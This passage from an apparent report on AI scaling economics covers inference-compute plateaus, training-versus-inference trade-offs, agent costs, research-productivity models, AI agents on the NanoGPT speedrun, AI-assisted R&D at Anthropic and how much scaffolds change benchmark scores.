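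All ten models tested on a set of hacking exercises were still improving at 50 million tokens. In a simulated attack on a computer network, with a limit of 100 million tokens, two of five models levelled off, apparently for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got stuck early, while Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps.

Some plateaus may come from how the tests were run. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, more than 90 per cent of the runs without feedback stopped because the model kept submitting the same answer, long before it ran out of tokens. Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where the larger budget raised scores by 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. A different scaffold might have kept the models searching productively for longer.

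A maximum score of 100 per cent does not explain every plateau. Fogelson and colleagues point out that Elo ratings and METR's time horizon have no upper limit in principle, yet both flatten as inference compute grows.

The scores of newer models tend to level off at a higher value and after more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solved harder tasks, and did so more reliably, but did not consistently use fewer tokens. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a larger collection of published scores. Scores levelled off in every half-year period, but at higher values over time and usually after more tokens. The gain per extra token showed no consistent trend. Better training seems to extend the range over which inference compute is useful without making the returns within that range steeper.

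McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones with the same total budget. Using ten attempts raised the success rate from 42 to 61 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50 to 78 per cent on HealthBench, but by only 3 to 6 points on the other three benchmarks, where the model has to work through many steps. These figures assume that someone can recognise the best attempt, which is a strong assumption for medical advice. On FrontierMath, three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one.

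### Trading training for inference

A developer who wants a better result can train a better model or use more compute when running the existing one. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, estimated how much training compute and inference compute can replace each other. They studied several techniques, including repeated sampling and search in board games, and expected the following for models of the GPT-4 generation:

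| Kind of task | Increase in inference compute | Training compute it can replace |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | About 10 times |
| Tasks that need step-by-step reasoning or split into easier parts | 100 to 1,000 times | About 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many parallel attempts | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

They had seen the last case only in programming and formal mathematics. The first row excludes tasks that depend on specific facts, because a model that never learned a fact usually cannot work it out by thinking longer.

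Some of the evidence comes from the board game Hex, where Andy Jones measured the same trade-off in 2021. Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended his experiments with programs that look ahead through possible moves. Weak programs needed about 40 times as much search to make up for a tenfold cut in training. Close to perfect play, the trade-off disappeared because no amount of training made up for too little search. From these two studies, Ord concluded in his governance work for Forethought that a tenfold increase in inference compute is often worth a three- to tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

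The exchange has limits in both directions. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* puts the workable range at a few orders of magnitude in many cases. Combining techniques extends this range less than one might hope, because they often correct the same mistakes. Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations to save at most a factor of 100 to 1,000.

More recent models fit the first row of the table. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, the best models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,000 tokens to reach 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond. The best models trained with a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. The difference in inference compute is probably smaller than 14-fold, because models trained with more compute are usually larger and need more computation for each token. The comparison also mixes models of different ages, so some of the difference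 may come from better methods.

A cleaner comparison is between two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one had nine times the training compute and scored higher at every token budget. On a test of scientific programming, it also gained five times as much from each extra token. On a test of customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more, possibly because the tasks were easy enough for it. On the hardest tasks, where users would most like to use extra inference, it is a poor substitute for training.

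The choice also depends on the number of queries. In the running example, the model cost $1 billion to train and costs 30 cents a query. If it needs 14 times as many tokens to match a model with ten times the training compute, a query costs $4.20. The better-trained model costs $9 billion more upfront and, because it is larger, 95 cents a query. It becomes cheaper after about 2.8 billion queries of this difficulty. For a few million hard questions, it is far cheaper to have the smaller model generate more tokens.

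### What agents cost near their limits

METR's headline figure, the time horizon, measures the length of task an agent can complete but not the cost. Ord tried to fill this gap in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* He defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of a task at its time horizon divided by the hours a skilled person would need. If an agent costs $20 to run on a task that takes a person two hours, its hourly cost is $10, even if it finishes in five minutes.

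Ord took his figures from a chart that METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5. The chart shows how each agent's time horizon grows with spending. At first the horizon grows faster than the spending, so the hourly cost falls to a minimum, which Ord calls the sweet spot. The hourly cost then rises as the curve flattens. The minimum was about $40 an hour for o3 and 40 cents for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The human engineers cost about $120 an hour.

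Agents cost much more per hour near the limit of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. The shorter task therefore cost roughly $10 and the longer one $240, about 25 times as much for a task 2.7 times as long. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it fails half the time, o3 cost about $350 an hour, nearly three times the human rate.

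Ord also found that agents with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and near the plateau. He takes this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially and that part of METR's trend comes from unsustainable spending. If so, agents will be able to do long tasks some time before anyone can afford to use them for such work.

The chart clearly shows the steep rise for each agent, but the rise from one generation to the next is much less certain because Ord had only a handful of models and compared cost with time horizon instead of release date. The prices for OpenAI's reasoning models were METR's estimates, which Ord suspects were several times too high. Another METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars, shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the rest.

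In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), a later exchange with readers, Ord said he would not be surprised if time horizons kept growing partly because of higher spending, since the benchmark does not account for cost. He also calculated the cost of reliability, assuming an agent's risk of failing is the same in every minute. An agent that completes 70-minute tasks half the time at $100 each would then complete one-minute tasks 99 per cent of the time for about $1.43 each, the same cost per minute of work. Ord accepts later evidence that the risk is not constant, so the figure is only a rough guide.

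### The falling cost of a fixed task

Epoch AI replied to Ord that the burden of inference costs may not last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 per cent on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, a rate equivalent to fivefold a year.

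Developers can cut inference costs by using smaller models, better chips and more efficient ways to run the same model. They can also train models to reason more briefly, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. Epoch AI estimates that costs fall five- to tenfold a year, but thinks the decline might slow because a model below a certain size probably cannot be a capable agent, however well its developer trains it.

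Later price data suggest an even faster fall. Ruiloba Portilla calculated the cost of running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a collection of benchmarks, with the cheapest model that reached a given score. The median fall across scores was 73-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to more precise estimates was 32,000-fold a year, mainly because o1 had been extraordinarily expensive at one score. Without that score, the average was 27-fold.

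These figures probably exaggerate the fall in prices for practical work. They track the cheapest model at each benchmark score, and small models often do better on benchmarks than in use. Prices can also fall because a company accepts a lower profit. Epoch AI has similar doubts about its own earlier estimate, a median of 50-fold. A fall of several-fold a year seems a safe estimate, but the rate is not known to within a factor of ten.

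Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives a lower figure for capacity. In November 2026 it reported that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold. If both figures cover the same chips, each unit of compute could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

Ord and Epoch AI can both be right, because Ord tracks the cost of the hardest task agents can do at each date, while Epoch AI tracks the cost of the same task over time. In the next table, which uses invented numbers, the cost of any given task falls fivefold each year. Each year's new agents can also do a task twice as long as the previous year's hardest task, at three times the cost.

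| Task | Cost in year 1 | Cost in year 2 | Cost in year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour of human work | $100 | $20 | $4 |
| Two hours | Not possible | $300 | $60 |
| Four hours | Not possible | Not possible | $900 |

The cost falls quickly along each row, as Epoch AI expects. But the longest possible task costs $100, then $300, then $900, and its hourly cost rises from $100 to $150 to $225, as Ord fears. A company that wants the same one-hour job done every year therefore pays less each year, while one that always needs the longest possible task pays more.

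The remaining disagreement is about how long a new ability stays too expensive to use. In an extreme case, o3 scored 88 per cent on ARC-AGI at its highest setting, at an estimated $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person could solve one for about $3. Ord (2025) noted in April that the estimate for a lower setting had since risen tenfold, from $20 to $200, which would put the highest setting at about $30,000.

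Closing a 10,000-fold gap takes six to seven years if costs fall fourfold a year, the rate Ord assumed. It takes four to six years at Epoch AI's rate and two to three at the rates in Ruiloba Portilla's data. Few tasks start so far above the human price. o3's longest tasks cost $350 an hour and would have matched the human price after a little over nine months even at Ord's rate, though o3 would still have failed at them half the time.

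## Research talent: a cost paid by the year

A fixed task gets cheaper each year partly because researchers find ways to do it with less computation. Developers pay for this research through monthly salaries, which they owe regardless of the results. Nobody has directly measured the returns to hiring more researchers, by comparing otherwise identical laboratories with ten, a hundred and a thousand of them, so the evidence comes from economic models, staff numbers and a few small experiments.

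### How research multiplies compute

Research pays off mainly by raising algorithmic efficiency, which multiplies the physical compute a developer has:

effective compute = A × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is physical training compute. Better training text raises A just as better algorithms do, so Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* considers the usual name, algorithmic progress, a bit of a misnomer.

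Estimates of how fast A grows differ by more than a factor of ten, largely because they measure different things. *Algorithmic progress in language models* covers pretraining from 2012 to 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tests individual pretraining inventions at different scales. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) covers all stages of training. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measures how fast the prices of openly available models fall, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. The table draws partly on estimates collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

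| Source | What became more efficient | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining of small models | 1.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3 |
| *The Price of Progress* | Inference on a science test | 3.2 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | All stages of training | 3.5 |
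| Ho and colleagues | Training to a given capability score | 6 |
| Epoch AI | All stages of training | 10 |
| *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* | Matching an existing model, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 |

The last row is so high partly because imitation is easier than discovery. It also depends heavily on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Their developers seem to have used a great deal of compute to make up for less efficient methods, so almost any later model looks efficient by comparison.

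On the capability index of Ho and colleagues, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units. A threefold yearly gain in efficiency therefore adds 0.19 units a year, and a sixfold gain adds 0.30. Physical compute, growing four- to fivefold a year, adds 0.23 to 0.27. By these figures, research and compute contributed roughly equally, though it remains unsettled which contributed more.

In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. The modest training compute of most Claude models released in 2026 fits that view, as do the scores that Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) takes from Kaplan's article. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index, so the gains must have come from work done after pretraining. However,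 that work included additional RL compute as well as better methods. Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas.

### Shifting the curve or making it steeper

If capability follows the logarithm of effective compute, then

capability = a + b log A + b log T

Research raises the whole curve by b log A but does not change b, the gain from further compute. Ord's argument about the scaling paradox relies on b staying the same.

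Most of the inventions that Gundlach and colleagues tested save about the same proportion of compute at every scale, and together they reduce compute by less than a factor of ten. Two others save a larger proportion as models grow.

One was the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design, the LSTM, in 2017. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the Transformer needed about 1/6 of the LSTM's compute in training runs of 10^15 operations and 1/28 at 10^17. Extrapolating to the larger runs of 2017 gives a saving of a factor of 91. The first two figures imply that the saving grows roughly as compute to the power 0.33. Ten times the compute therefore improves a Transformer as much as 22 times the compute would improve an LSTM, which makes b about a third larger.

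The other was the switch from the 2020 scaling advice to the Chinchilla rule. After a thousandfold increase in compute, a developer following the old advice would use 6 times the original amount of text instead of 32 times, and the loss from this imbalance would keep growing.

*Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* credits these two changes with 91 per cent of all efficiency gains, extrapolated to training runs of 2 × 10^23 operations. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the Chinchilla change as the correction of one mistake, so that gain cannot be repeated. Ord's claim is therefore wrong about two large past steps, but those steps give little reason to expect the curve to keep getting steeper.

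They also mean that some of the benefit of research depends on growing compute. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

With T fixed at 10, improving A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100. Improving A further doesn't help until the developer gets more chips. They add that researchers may have concentrated on methods for large models because they expected compute to grow, and might have found other methods if compute had not grown.

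How much this distorts measured efficiency depends on how people measure it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have risen 3.3-fold. But if the company had used the new methods with only its 2025 compute, the old methods might have needed 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match the result, a 2.5-fold gain. Davidson guesses that companies make such comparisons every few months, so the bias stays small because compute grows little in that time. The bias should be much larger in an estimate that covers a decade.

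### A model of research output

Economists often describe research with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, it reads

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

where L is research effort, for example the number of researchers, and c is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. It is usually between 0 and 1, because people working at the same time often try the same ideas. With λ = 0.6, doubling the staff raises the growth rate by only 52 per cent.

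The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β = 0.6, a staff of constant size achieves only about half its former growth rate once efficiency has tripled. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, mentions two easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: the Chinchilla correction and the removal of duplicate passages from web text.

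For efficiency to grow at a steady rate, the staff must grow just fast enough to make up for the harder ideas. In that case

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of L)

An r of 1 means each doubling of research effort yields one doubling of efficiency. Economists can use the formula to estimate r from two trends without knowing λ or β separately.

The value of r matters most if AI systems take over all the research. If the number of chips is fixed and doubling efficiency lets the developer run twice as many AI systems, L rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). When r is above 1, the supply of AI researchers grows fast enough to outweigh ideas getting harder to find, so progress accelerates without any new chips; when r is below 1, progress slows down. The table assumes that λ is 0.6 and that the first doubling of efficiency takes six months.

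| r | β | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 6.7 months | 9.1 months | 15.3 months |
| 1 | 0.6 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 5.6 months | 4.5 months | 3.2 months |
| 2 | 0.3 | 4.9 months | 2.6 months | 0.9 months |

Published estimates of r fall both above and below 1. Tadepalli lists central values of 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, and estimates 1.07 for AI research, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52. Much of the spread comes from uncertainty about how fast A grows. If research effort triples each year, r is 0.8 when efficiency grows 2.5-fold, 1 when it grows threefold, 1.6 at sixfold and 2.1 at tenfold. All four efficiency growth rates appear in the earlier table.

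An r above 1 may not be enough. Tadepalli argues that AI must also take over a growing share of research tasks quickly enough, or the tasks left to people will delay the rest. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of simulations, but Tadepalli does not offer this figure as a probability because the inputs are so uncertain.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much AI must help for progress to sustain its own acceleration when AI does only part of the research. Assuming that r is 1, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude, but even if that is right, it comes to only 9 per cent a point over those 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise, so the 9 per cent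 figure fits the past two years better than it will fit the next two.

### Where the logarithm comes from

In Jones's model, if research effort (L) grows steadily, the efficiency of methods (A) follows a power law, L^r. With r = 1, ten times the effort eventually makes methods ten times as efficient, so returns to research are not logarithmic when measured by efficiency.

But capability follows the logarithm of A, so research contributes b × r × log L. Each tenfold increase in research effort adds 0.39 index units, so a hundredfold increase adds 0.78. This matches Cotton-Barratt's law for research in general, but for a different reason: efficiency gains multiply, and the capability index is logarithmic, so each multiplication becomes an addition.

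The result depends on β being above zero. If β were zero, ideas would not get harder to find, every hour of work would cut the required compute by the same percentage, and capability would rise linearly with total hours. A hobbyist competition offers one of the few chances to check whether β is above zero.

### The price of a 1 per cent speed-up

In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model to a target loss as quickly as possible. The target and the hardware (eight GPUs) are fixed, but contestants may change almost anything about the training method. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, setting 82 records.

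In July 2026, METR estimated what those improvements had cost. Its researchers interviewed two of the most active contributors and had an AI model estimate the hours behind each record from the code and discussion. The total was about 1,650 hours, or $250,000 at $150 an hour. Early on, each 1 per cent reduction in training time cost around $200, because contributors were mostly borrowing existing techniques. From the nineteenth record onwards, each 1 per cent reduction took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500.

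The hours of work needed for each further gain then stayed nearly constant while the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. Taken literally, this would put β close to zero, but METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range. The hours are also rough guesses; one contributor remembered spending 40 hours on a record that the AI model estimated had taken about 7. The contributors said that good ideas were getting scarcer, but their growing experience and better tools made up for it.

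METR then gave AI agents the same job. It defined an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which people and the agent would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than people on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. Each agent started from the March 2026 record, a training time of about 86 seconds, and had 32 GPUs and up to $10,000 to spend over five days. The table shows the two best results, with the horizon under three assumptions about how much it costs for people to achieve a 1 per cent speed-up.

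| Agent's model | Confirmed speed-up | Horizon at $1,000 | Horizon at $2,500 | Horizon at $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 1.5% | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 1% | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |

At $2,500 for each 1 per cent, people would have achieved about 4 per cent with $10,000. The horizons exist because people's progress was close to linear in spending, while the newer agents improved roughly with the logarithm of spending, at least into the thousands of dollars, so the agents started well and then fell behind. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, made no real progress, and their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements.

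Returns fell partly because the agents mostly tried small adjustments. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the training program, largely by varying the same few settings. The competition's maintainer judged about 70 per cent of the agents' ideas good enough to adopt and especially liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data. Others were tricks specific to this target that would not help other models.

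Experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of the cost of most runs, because the agents had all 32 GPUs available throughout. METR does not expect that a cheaper set-up would have changed the final speed-up much.

### Whether researchers can replace compute

Human contributors to the speedrun spent little on GPUs and said they were short of ideas, not compute, but their test runs took minutes. A developer of large models has to check whether an idea that works in a small model still works in a large one, which is expensive. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other training that did not lead directly to a released model.

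Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

R = [a E^ρ + (1 − a) L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

R is research output, E is compute for experiments, L is research labour, and a sets the relative weights of compute and labour. The elasticity σ measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. In the table, the two inputs have equal weight, output starts at 1, and only labour increases while compute stays fixed.

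| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | Unlimited |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | Unlimited |

If σ is below 1, a shortage of chips limits what extra researchers, human or AI, can achieve no matter how many are added, but if σ is above 1, enough researchers can make up for almost any shortage.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ in 2025 from the staff, compute and relative prices at leading AI companies. When they counted all research compute alike, labour and compute were good substitutes. When they instead measured compute by how many experiments near the size of the largest current models it could support, labour could hardly replace it. The data cannot show which result is right. The answer depends on whether useful experiments must grow along with the models, which a company could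 test by giving some of its teams extra staff and others extra compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this test or, as a cheaper alternative, asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both.

### AI systems as researchers

A better researcher needs fewer experiments to reach the same result. *TasteVal* (2026), a benchmark by P-Zero Research, measures this skill in AI models with eight open-ended research problems. The model designs each experiment and interprets the outcome, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, does the programming. P-Zero Research also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem. If a model reaches the best human expert's score with half the experimental compute, it counts as having twice the expert's "taste".

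On *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts. Since December 2025 this multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. If experiments are the bottleneck, better taste eases it, because a researcher who needs half the compute for each project can run twice as many on the same chips. But *TasteVal* provides the problems in advance, so it does not test whether a model can choose worthwhile ones.

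Inside companies, AI helps more with some research tasks than with others. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23 to 46 per cent between March and October 2026. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

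METR tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic using internal data from mid-August to late October 2026. The main result, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that scores on Anthropic's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After ruling out faster growth in training compute, METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Many specialists had expected less. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

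Because the index is logarithmic, a 1.9-fold speedup implies a very large change in efficiency. Suppose physical compute used to grow 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, so that effective compute grew 13.5-fold. Nearly doubling the yearly gain in points would then require effective compute to grow about 140-fold a year. If physical compute still grew 4.5-fold, efficiency would have to grow about 31-fold, far above most estimates. Research may have sped up that much, or the index may be rising faster than general ability because its tasks are easy to check and suit RL training. Infobae reports that METR gave the second possibility as a reason its figure might be too high.

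Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains in informal polls, where users of the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a faster worker does not make the whole company equally fast. In the CES model with σ = 0.5 and equal weights, 12 times the labour raises research output only 1.8-fold. The match with METR's estimate is a coincidence of the chosen numbers, but the example shows that both figures could be roughly true.

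Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it would risk giving others "a road map" for going faster.

### Hiring, pay and leaks

Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2022 and 2025. OpenAI's grew about 2.3-fold a year, a figure Tadepalli uses. If pay stayed constant, OpenAI's payroll would grow about 12-fold in three years. The steady yearly gains in efficiency therefore came from exponentially growing staff costs, much as steady gains from pretraining came from exponentially growing compute. Headcount is only a rough measure of research effort, though, because it includes salespeople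 and lawyers.

Pay per person has also risen, at least at the top. Pueyo (2026) reports in *The $100M Worker* that, after the bidding for researchers in 2025, technology companies were offering some individuals more than $100 million, and argues that such offers make sense. A company that spends $10 billion a year on compute would recover $100 million from a single discovery that cut its compute needs by 1 per cent.

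Such offers make less sense if researchers are interchangeable, as the standard model assumes. Tadepalli points out that, under this model, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If no number of average researchers can replace a few exceptional ones, companies have good reason to compete for those few. But hiring a researcher away from a rival adds nothing to the industry's total research effort, so rising pay can make spending on talent grow much faster than the effort it buys. An older estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues also cite, put researchers' pay at about a third of the cost of developing an AI model.

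A company pays for a discovery once and can use it in every later model, whereas it has to repeat a training run. In the running example, where a developer spends $1 billion on training and 30 cents on each of 100 billion queries, a method that cut all computation by 1 per cent would save $10 million on training and $300 million on answering queries. Because the second saving grows with the number of queries, the same research is worth far more to a company with many customers.

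Rivals also benefit from a new idea once they learn of it. In the NanoGPT speedrun, an original idea took about eight times as much work for each 1 per cent of improvement as a borrowed one. The Transformer and the Chinchilla rule were published in papers, so any developer can use them without paying for the research. Researchers who change employers also take what they know with them. Companies can delay this spread by keeping results secret, but the high catch-up rates suggest that the advantage often doesn't last long.

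Using AI for research adds a cost that rises with use, unlike a fixed annual salary. According to OpenAI, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day in October 2026 at the prices outside customers pay, 62 per cent more than in September. Over 250 working days that comes to $600,000, twice the $300,000 that METR considers a reasonable starting salary for a junior AI researcher. The top tenth each used at least $23,000 worth a day. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. When the company asked researchers what they would give up to keep these agents for three months, the median answer was 30 per cent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its staff.

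Unlike a researcher's salary, the cost of an AI agent rises with every experiment it plans and every line of code it writes. Research done by agents is therefore a per-use cost, like answering customers' queries. A developer can expand this research within hours, whereas hiring takes months, but doing so requires chips that could otherwise be used for training or for paying customers.

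## Design and usability: improvements without an established scaling law

Developers also pay people to improve the software around a finished model. Some build scaffolds, which change what the model can do, for example by letting it run a program and read the error message. Test scores can measure these gains. Others work on interfaces and product design, which change how much of the model's ability people use. The results of this work appear in the number of users or the amount of work they finish, and a new chat window can attract millions of people without raising test scores.

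### Expressing design as training compute

A five-point gain may be trivial on one test and large on another, so scores alone do not show which scaffold helped more. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit called the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores 40 per cent alone and 55 per cent with a scaffold, and that a model would need training compute C′ to score 55 per cent without the scaffold. Then

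compute-equivalent gain = C′/C

If the second model would take five times the training compute, the gain is 5.

Davidson and colleagues calculated this figure from published results for many kinds of improvement, including prompts, scaffolds and small amounts of extra training. Most gains were above 5 and some were above 20. The table gives five examples, all from the early 2020s.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off compute, as a share of training | Running cost |
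|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (a model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools) | Over 20 on tests of facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Asking the model to think step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| LATS (an agent that searches through possible solutions) | Over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
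| InstructGPT (training on human examples and preferences) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | 0.31% | Unchanged |

Many of the gains are lower bounds, because the improved model beat a larger plain one and nobody had tested a plain model big enough to match it. The costs exclude engineers' pay.

A gain of 20 does not make a model as good overall as one with 20 times the training, because more training helps with almost everything, while a tool such as a calculator helps with arithmetic. The gain can also change with the size of the model, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found for the Transformer. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* concludes that the data are too sparse for good forecasts and that the "average task" such forecasts rely on is ill-defined. It is also unclear how gains combine, since different techniques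 often correct the same mistakes.

These problems also affect an informal Anthropic estimate, cited in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), that such improvements add a further threefold gain in efficiency each year. At that rate, they would raise capability nearly as much each year as growth in physical compute does.

A scaffold's compute-equivalent gain can depend on how many attempts the model gets at each question. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent repeatedly rewrite the scaffold of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and compared the result with GPT-OSS-120B, which had nine times the training compute, in a basic scaffold. On LawBench, where the model predicts criminal charges, the small model scored 16 points higher than the large one with one attempt per question, so the improved scaffold's compute-equivalent gain was more than 9. With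 64 attempts, the small model solved 56 per cent of the questions and the large one 60 per cent, so the gain was less than 9.

The new scaffold mostly made occasional successes more frequent. It raised the small model's single-attempt score by 25 points, and about 21 of those came from questions the model had solved at least once in 64 attempts with the old scaffold.

A scaffold can help more when it gives the model new information. In one search test, the model had to find out who produced the film *Blow Out*. With the basic scaffold, its second search repeated the question, and the model did not find the right article in any of 128 attempts. With the improved scaffold, it searched for a name it had just discovered, found the article 125 times and answered correctly 122 times. But the improvement across all the hard questions was small. The original model solved 71 per cent of them within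 128 attempts, the improved versions solved 71 to 73 per cent, and a model four times the size solved 78 per cent.

### The same model in different scaffolds

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice between similarly strong models. On SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9 per cent of tasks in a standard scaffold and 55.4 per cent in Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. This 9.5-point difference is almost twice the 4.9-point range among the six leading models when all used the standard scaffold. On another test, o4-mini's score differed by nearly 48 points between two scaffolds.

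Many of these comparisons rely on a single run of each combination, although scores vary by chance. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, cite a study in which ten identical runs on one programming test differed by up to 6 points. They therefore ran seven models in three scaffolds and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome between success and failure in 13 per cent of cases, the same share as rerunning the same scaffold, while switching models changed it in 26 per cent.

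On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average across four models. Claude Code has long instructions and many specialised tools, while mini-SWE-agent gives the model just a command line.

The exceptions depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, a third scaffold, OpenCode, scored 8 to 9 points lower than the others, apparently because it did not prompt the model to continue when an answer reached the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the 45 hardest tasks but less than 2 points higher on the larger set.

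Other recent tests also found small effects from scaffolding. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that neither product gave Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5 a longer time horizon than METR's own simple scaffolds. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026), changing the model moved the average score by up to 12.7 points, but no difference between scaffolds was statistically significant.

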